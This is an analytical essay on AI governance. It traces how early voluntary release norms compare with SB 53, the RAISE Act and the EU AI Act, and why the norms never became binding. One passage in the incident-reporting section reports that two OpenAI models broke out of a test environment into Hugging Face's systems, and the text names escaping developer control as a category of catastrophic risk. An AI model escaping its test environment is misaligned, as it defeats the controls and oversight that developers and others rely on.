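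California's lawmakers defined catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Under this definition, a company can release a model that it knows is very good at writing scam emails without disclosing that ability. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

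California's definition cleverly keeps each release from becoming part of the baseline for judging the next one's marginal risk, at least for risks from information. It excludes those risks only if people can already find the information in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that earlier models gave it too.

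SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds and choose their own safeguards. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a promise like those made in Seoul becomes legally enforceable in California once the developer writes it into the framework. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The threat of fines could also reward vague promises, which are harder to breach.

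### Publishing usage rules

Publishing usage rules was the easiest request to satisfy, since most companies did so anyway. In California, the release report must now include any general restrictions on how people may use the model. In the EU, the documentation for companies that build on a model must include its acceptable use policy.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report disclosing any restrictions on how their models may be used, but it does not require them to have restrictions. It also does not specifically require the rate limits, content filters and monitoring that the three companies had suggested for enforcing usage rules. A company might have to enforce its rules if it relied on them in its safety framework, but otherwise the law does not require it to check whether users follow them.

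### Sharing lessons

The 2022 statement asked companies to publish what they learned about safety and misuse. Companies have since done some of this voluntarily. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The tests were useful, but both companies had already released the models.

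The laws require developers to report incidents rather than lessons learned. In California, frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will require ordinary reports within 72 hours. The EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

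These reports go to governments, and both states exempt them from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Another developer might therefore wait a year to learn of an incident elsewhere, and still not learn enough to prevent a similar one. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid with regulators, but the original request was largely meant to help competitors learn from each other's mistakes.

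The American definition of an incident also excludes the theft or leak of model weights unless someone dies or is injured as a result. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA would probably not have qualified, even if the model had been large enough.

Reporting duties don't guarantee that authorities hear about incidents first. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

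### Letting outside researchers in

Independent researchers have gained much less. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Article 53 give them no right to study a model. In California and New York, sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore give researchers early access without having to publish a release report, but it is also free to refuse them.

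The closest thing to the Stanford board is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and to publish the criteria for choosing among applicants. A researcher could apply much as under the Stanford proposal, but the company picks the evaluators without a board's recommendation, and the purpose is to monitor systemic risk rather than to support any worthwhile research.

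The code is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they are meeting their legal duties. Those that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

The Stanford researchers had also wanted developers to share computing time. SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan, but not build, CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to computing power. The cluster could help academics train and study models without asking a company. The consortium can start only once the legislature funds it.

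### Who reviews a model before release

Earlier proposals for California's AI safety law included mandatory third-party audits, but legislators left them out of the final version, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The law instead requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, and a developer may lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

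New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The form asks for the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and nobody reviews the model. The state is preparing to enforce the rules. It has opened registration, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

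The EU goes furthest. Signatories to the code of practice must have independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models itself, even before release. It can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall can't retrieve downloaded weights.

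Even in the EU, developers don't need permission to release a model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will, but doesn't have to wait for an evaluation. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues aren't enough.

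The EU AI Office may also lack the staff to do much more. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the new powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the staff supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030.

Government institutes in the US and Britain test models by agreement with the companies that develop them. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assess their models' risks and capabilities (Decrypt's *OpenAI and Anthropic Open Up to US AI Safety Institute*). The agreements covered major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has also relied on companies' cooperation. These institutes have more expertise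 and better access than a conference's ethics reviewers, and can handle classified information. But under these agreements, an institute that finds a serious problem can only advise the company, which is roughly the power the Stanford board would have had.

Developers still make most release decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that it would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest of those abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had also used staged release for GPT-2 in 2019. California can now hold the company to its published framework, but OpenAI wrote that framework and chose the testers.

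### Influence and resemblance

Many of these duties resemble what the earlier groups asked for, but there is little evidence that lawmakers took them from the 2020–2022 proposals. Article 53 and the Commission's explanations of it don't mention any of the proposals. The White House commitments don't credit the joint statement either, although OpenAI signed both. People who worry about the same technology often arrive at similar precautions independently, especially obvious ones such as telling customers what a product can't do.

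The best-documented influence is on vocabulary. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate "foundation models", the term Bommasani and his Stanford colleagues introduced in 2021, and define them in similar words.

Two of the four people who proposed the Stanford review board, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, later helped write the report of a California expert working group. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the governor set up the group after vetoing an earlier safety bill. The legislature praised the group's principles in the opening findings of SB 53. Some influence from the Stanford proposal is therefore plausible, but Bommasani and Liang had spent the intervening years measuring transparency, and SB 53 resembles that work much more than the board. SB 53 also omits the legal protection for independent evaluators that the report had favoured.

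Lawmakers did acknowledge learning from later voluntary practice. In the findings of both states' laws, they noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and argued that a mandate was necessary because not all of them disclosed enough. A voluntary norm can evidently become law once most large companies follow it. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic as a supporter, and a company that already publishes a framework loses little when its rivals must publish one too.

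### The cryptography decision of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, a decision that no community board had reviewed.

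Withholding the details is easier to justify here than it was for GPT-2, because a replacement for the weak cryptography already exists and others can switch to it without knowing how the attacks work. The US standards agency NIST has approved newer encryption that uses different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect it. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027.

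Anthropic had not withheld all such research. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, whereas the December findings do concern cryptography in use. That is a sensible criterion for withholding research, but Anthropic and OpenAI chose it themselves.

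The statement cites no law that required the two private companies to tell the government, and no journal or funder was involved. In the bird-flu case, the US government had paid for the experiments, and an advisory board recorded its votes and reasons. The companies and government officials settled this matter in private, so outsiders can't tell who proposed what or whether anyone disagreed.

On 2 December three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and the administration coordinated their statements.

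A volunteer board like the one Stanford proposed would have been a poor place to discuss the weaknesses themselves, since each additional reader could leak them. It could still have agreed on general rules beforehand, such as which outside cryptographers should check a finding, which other governments should hear of it, and how long the details may stay secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether or when they will publish their methods.

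## Why the 2020–2022 proposals did not become binding

None of the AI efforts of 2020–2022 passed all four tests of a binding norm. The rules for recombinant DNA and human subjects came much closer, at least for researchers who needed public money.

| | Clear duty | Outside check | Costly breach | Covers those who never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI's recommendations | Mostly vague | Only at venues that chose to adopt them | No | No |
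| NeurIPS ethics review | Clear procedure, vague standard | Yes | Rejection of the paper | Only people who submit papers |
| Stanford's grant review | Clear procedure, vague standard | Yes, by colleagues | Loss of the grant | Only applicants |
| Stanford's proposed review board | Clear steps, but no duty to take part | Of researchers, not developers | Embarrassment | No |
| Joint statement by three companies | One practice in seven | No | No | No |
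| Open letter on GPT-4chan | No written rule | Yes, after the event | Disapproval | Condemned an outsider but could not stop him |
| BLOOM's licence | Fairly clear | Nobody assigned | A lawsuit, in theory | Anyone who uses BLOOM |
| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | Yes | Local committees, with NIH above them | Loss of funding | Funded institutions, but not private firms |
| Institutional review boards | Yes | Yes | The study cannot start | Federally funded research and drug trials |
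| NSABB on bird flu | No duty to submit | Yes | None of its own | No |

The most important difference, shown in the last column, is how much of the field the rules covered. Biology's rules applied to most of the field, including people who thought them foolish, though never to everyone. No AI effort came close to that coverage.

A full explanation has to cover both why developers did not restrain themselves and why nobody with authority made them do so. Most of the usual explanations cover only one.

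### Public money

The largest AI developers did not need grants, so no funder could threaten to withhold money from them as NIH could from universities. This explanation fits the table, in which the biological and medical rules were strong where public money was involved and usually weak where it was not.

Drug trials are the main exception, because a regulator that controls access to the market can also require review of privately funded trials. The EU and California have also imposed duties on AI developers without funding them. Public money is therefore one source of authority among several, but it can be used faster because a funder can change its grant conditions without waiting for a legislature.

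The lack of public funding explains why there was no faster way than legislation to make AI rules binding, but it does not explain why legislators had not passed such rules.

### One release is enough

The Stanford researchers' worry about a lone developer follows the same arithmetic as leaks by people who receive a model's weights. Suppose that *n* developers can each train a similar model, and that each has the same probability *p* of releasing it, whatever the others do. One developer holds back with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that two hold back is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and the chance that all *n* do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore

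1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Developers | Chance of a release if *p* is 10% | If *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |

The right-hand column is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on persuasion. A community norm that halved each developer's chance of releasing a dangerous model would be a remarkable success, but with twenty developers, at least one would probably still release it. To keep the overall chance below 10%, each developer's chance of release, *p*, would have to be about half a percent.

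*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to people who all mean well. Each person estimates an action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is actually harmful, anyone who takes it has overestimated its value. In one example, the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead, while the chance that at least one of four people does so is about half.

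This model fits arguments about releasing AI models well because nobody in it is greedy or reckless, and many people who published weights sincerely thought that openness did more good than harm.

Real developers do not decide independently, though, so the chance of a release could be higher or lower than if they did. Connor Leahy, for example, kept his replica of GPT-2 private after talking with OpenAI. If ten developers relied on the same evidence and always reached the same decision, the chance of a release would be only 10%, the same as for one developer. But one release can make the next more likely, because withholding a model achieves less when people can already download a similar one.

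Developers also differ in how willing they are to publish. EleutherAI formed to replicate GPT-3 in the open, so its *p* for a model of that size was close to 1. One such developer makes a release almost certain, even if the other nineteen are very cautious. The formula also covers only one decision, but developers face a new one with every model, and it does not account for how much harm a release would do.

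GPT-2 fits this explanation well, since two students published a replica despite OpenAI's caution. The moratorium on recombinant DNA fits less well, because it held even though any laboratory able to do the experiments could have broken it. Bostrom and colleagues cite it as an example of how a group can escape the problem by agreeing to wait until its members decide together what to do.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider a majority vote among everyone capable of acting as a remedy, and ask whether someone who plans to go ahead regardless of the result should get a vote. Developers on Stanford's proposed board would have been in a milder version of this position, since they could help review a request and then ignore the recommendation.

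Voluntary restraint was fragile because one developer could undermine it by releasing a model alone. That danger was, if anything, a reason for governments to step in, so it does not explain why they left restraint voluntary.

### The cost of waiting

The Partnership and the Stanford researchers both worried that careful companies would fall behind. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, had analysed this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). If companies keep cutting safety work to match one another, they may all end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with riskier systems.

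Suppose that two companies are competing for $100 million of business. Each can spend $5 million and three months on safety tests before launching. If they launch together, they split the market equally. If only one of them skips the tests, it launches first and takes $70 million, leaving $30 million for the other. Skipping the tests also costs a company $10 million in expected lawsuits and lost reputation. (The numbers are invented.) A company's profit then depends on what its rival does:

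| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | $45 million | $25 million |
| Company skips the tests | $60 million | $40 million |

Each company makes $15 million more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and make $40 million each, although each would have made $45 million if both had tested. A fine of more than $15 million for skipping would make testing the better choice. Disapproval from other researchers would have the same effect if it cost a company that much, but it seldom does.

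This result depends on launching first being an advantage. If the companies split the market equally regardless of who launched first, testing would always earn more, $45 million compared with $40 million. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that launching first may not be an advantage, because a later company can benefit from the leader's research and knows more about the market. They describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic possibilities.

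"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Companies trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and all suffer if everyone cheats. The joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs did little to create these conditions. None of the three could check whether the others were monitoring their customers properly, and a lax company could still win business from a strict one.

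Commercial pressure is consistent with OpenAI's decision to stop approving customers' applications in advance, but it is a poor explanation for the most open releases. EleutherAI, BigScience and the students who replicated GPT-2 were not selling access to a model, and they gave away more than the companies did. Competition pushed companies with a product to sell to launch sooner, but not necessarily to publish their weights, which they often had a commercial reason to keep private.

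Commercial pressure does not make binding rules impossible, since drug companies also want to launch first and are still bound by safety rules. Askell and colleagues think such industries most plausibly avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and customers make companies pay more of the cost of unsafe products. On this view, competition in AI was dangerous largely because those pressures were weak.

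### Whether rivals may agree to hold back

The two companies in the example could solve their problem by both agreeing to test. But competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making agreements that harm customers, and an agreement to delay a product can look like one.

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies under EU law. The EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, much as the Sherman Act does in the United States. The EU prohibition can apply to foreign companies with customers in the EU, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

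Hua and Belfield discussed the Partnership on AI's publication project while it was still under way. They thought voluntary guidance and expert advice would usually be lawful. A conference's own policy, such as the one at NeurIPS, would probably fall outside the prohibition on anticompetitive agreements because it is not an agreement between competitors. A pact to withhold research or products would be much riskier because regulators might treat it as an agreement to limit output, which they can condemn without examining its effects.

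Companies could still ask for an exemption, but they would have to show that the pact brought real gains, that consumers shared them, that no milder measure would work, and that enough competition remained. Hua and Belfield expected this to be difficult. The amount of misuse a delay prevents is hard to measure, and a regulator could point to milder measures, such as redacting a paper or sharing it with a trusted group.

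After GPT-2, OpenAI recommended that laboratories communicate better, because it had not known whether others were about to publish similar models. But even a friendly warning to a competitor about unreleased work would reveal commercially sensitive plans, and the conversation could easily turn into an agreement to delay. Hua and Belfield suggested that companies instead send such work to an independent body, perhaps the Partnership, which would review it against objective criteria set in advance.

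The legally safest rules were therefore voluntary ones that every competitor could help to write. But there is little evidence that competition law kept the 2020–2022 proposals weak. Liang and colleagues did not mention it in 2022 when they gave developers the final decision. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, records that Belfield presented the competition law analysis at a conference in San Francisco that year, but no developer appears to have publicly given competition law as a reason for rejecting a shared rule on release.

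The law was also a much smaller obstacle to independent review than to an agreement between companies, and it did not stop governments from making their own rules.

The legal risk became much more concrete in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California, arguing that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

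Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

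Antitrust experts were less hostile to cooperation itself. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needed special protection. Most of the panel opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the Supreme Court may have ruled out weighing a benefit such as safety against a loss of competition. The Chamber printed selected answers without a count, so they are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

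In 2022, companies lacked recent US guidance on collaborating with competitors. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), US agencies had last issued such guidelines in 2000 and were updating them in July 2026.

The lawsuit makes it more plausible that careful company lawyers would have worried about an agreement on release. But no ruling has been publicly reported, and the plaintiffs are challenging an alleged slowdown of AI development as a whole, which is much broader than a shared rule on publishing weights. Events in 2026 also cannot show what deterred developers four years earlier.

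### Disagreement about whether restriction helps

Biologists disagreed about recombinant DNA too, but binding rules followed anyway.

The disagreement over AI was harder to manage than the one among biologists because some AI researchers thought restriction was itself dangerous. EleutherAI thought that withholding large models would hold back safety research, whereas a biologist who considered airlocks unnecessary only had to accept some expense and delay. The biologists started with strict precautions and relaxed them later, but that approach is unlikely to satisfy people who think the precautions themselves are harmful.

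The bird-flu dispute was similar in that redaction could also have hindered health officials. Restrictions seem much harder to sustain when people can make a serious safety argument against them.

People who favour some restriction can still disagree about what to restrict. Solaiman gives the example of sexual content, which some cultures do not consider unsafe but which local laws may forbid. She also notes that it was unclear who should be accountable when a model contributed to harm. A committee drafting release rules in 2022 would have had to settle such questions and also decide how dangerous the models were.

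Agreement would not have been enough, however, since even the broad condemnation of GPT-4chan had no force behind it.

### No convener and no disaster

The lack of a default convener, which Solaiman noted in 2023, was a serious problem for Stanford's board. Berg and his colleagues could address their 1974 request to the director of NIH, who had an organisation and money, but the Stanford researchers had nobody comparable to write to.

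The proposed Stanford review board never met, probably because it had no convener. Even if it had met, it would have had no authority over developers. The Partnership on AI and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) were both standing bodies, yet they could only advise.

The lack of a disaster does not by itself explain why the proposals did not become binding. The Tuskegee scandal and the anthrax letters both prompted the US government to act, but NIH wrote its guidelines before anyone had shown that recombinant DNA had harmed a person, and lawmakers later passed AI laws without waiting for a catastrophe on the scale those laws were meant to prevent.

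Disasters do not reliably produce enforceable rules. The Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi medical experiments, did not stop the Tuskegee study. A disaster involving a language model might have made politicians act sooner, but the precedents do not suggest that they needed one to act.

### Overtaken within a year

Liang and colleagues wrote in May 2022 that models might be unrecognisable in five years, but the problem they wanted to solve had changed within ten months.

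Stable Diffusion's weights leaked in the summer of 2022, leaving only 12 days to study the hosted version first. Solaiman notes that serious research into a model's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. ChatGPT followed in November, and LLaMA's weights leaked in early 2023. The LLaMA leak was especially awkward for the proposal because Meta had shared the weights with approved researchers, the kind of access the board would have organised.

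There were also more models to review. Solaiman found that the number of generative systems rose sharply after 2021, as did the number that developers kept closed. Each new developer that could train such a model made universal restraint less likely. Closed systems posed a different problem, because the Stanford board needed developers willing to share.

Rapid change in the field is a better explanation for the failure of the Stanford proposal than for that of the earlier ones. The Partnership's recommendations had been public for more than a year when Stable Diffusion appeared, and few conferences had adopted them. Although rapid change made the proposals look dated, it also drew politicians' attention, and ChatGPT's success may even have helped the cause of regulation. The White House obtained its first pledges from AI companies eight months after ChatGPT's launch.

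### Whether binding rules would have been a mistake

It may be good that the proposals did not become binding in 2022. Askell and colleagues wanted companies to cooperate on safety, but they warned that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation and increase risks to the public. Regulators who cannot measure how dangerous a system is may be too strict or too lenient, and companies can move to another country. Legislators in 2022 had no accepted safety standard, so they would have had to guess how strict to be.

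Binding rules written in this period might well have restricted the wrong models. A rule that kept the weights of BLOOM or OPT-175B private, for example, would have greatly hindered researchers and restricted models that legislators later judged too small to need a formal risk assessment.

The companies best placed to write the rules also had an interest in them. Hua and Belfield warned that a company with too much influence could skew publication norms against its rivals or new entrants, particularly because the line between dangerous and harmless research is vague. If the joint statement's API-based safeguards had become law, for example, developers of open models could have broken it even if their models were harmless.

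A more general argument against making people conform is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Bostrom and colleagues concede this point, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with the same access presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds on this concession to argue that the historical record does not support suppressing unilateral action.

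Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones. They also suggest that earlier scholars were too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone may have corrected for this. Modern science rewards originality and being first, so there is less deference to correct. AI research seems to fit this description, with its race to publish and its strong norm of openness.

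These arguments are strong against a ban on releasing models like those of 2022, but much weaker against a duty to test a model, publish the results and report serious incidents. Such a duty would have cost large developers little and given regulators some of the evidence they lacked. It would also have been easier to correct than a mistaken decision to publish weights. NIH began with strict rules and relaxed them as the dangers turned out to be small. It could do this fairly easily because the rules were conditions of funding. A detailed statute might have been harder to change, so a sensible law in 2022 would have left the details to an agency.

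### How well the cases separate the explanations

The best-supported explanation is the lack of authority over private developers. Binding rules took effect where someone controlled funding or market access, despite disagreement among scientists, commercial pressure on drug companies and, for recombinant DNA, the absence of any known accident. Without such control, even widespread agreement and permanent committees produced only advice.

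The argument from this evidence is partly circular. Two of the four tests ask whether breaking a rule has serious consequences and whether the rule covers people who never agreed to it, and a rule can hardly pass both unless somebody has authority. Saying that the proposals failed for lack of authority therefore partly repeats that they were not binding. The table also has only ten cases, and it includes the biological and medical ones because people in AI had already chosen them as examples to follow.

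The risk that one developer would release a model while others held back best explains why voluntary norms were not enough, because it exists even if every developer means well. However, this risk is hard to separate from commercial pressure. A company that releases a model because it expects a rival to do so is responding to both. Sincere beliefs are also hard to tell apart from business interests, since companies that sold API access tended to favor control, while Meta, which did not sell access to its models, favored openness.

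Competition law and the lack of a convener are weaker explanations. Each may have stopped a particular kind of cooperation, but neither prevented governments from legislating.

It is much harder to say why governments did not create the missing authority between 2020 and 2022. Large language models were unfamiliar to most voters, experts disagreed about them, and the models had caused no disaster. By the time the first binding duties took effect in 2025, the models were far more capable, hundreds of millions of people were using them, and the leading companies had already accepted some of the duties voluntarily. These changes all happened within about three years, so it is impossible to tell from the later laws which of them led governments to act.
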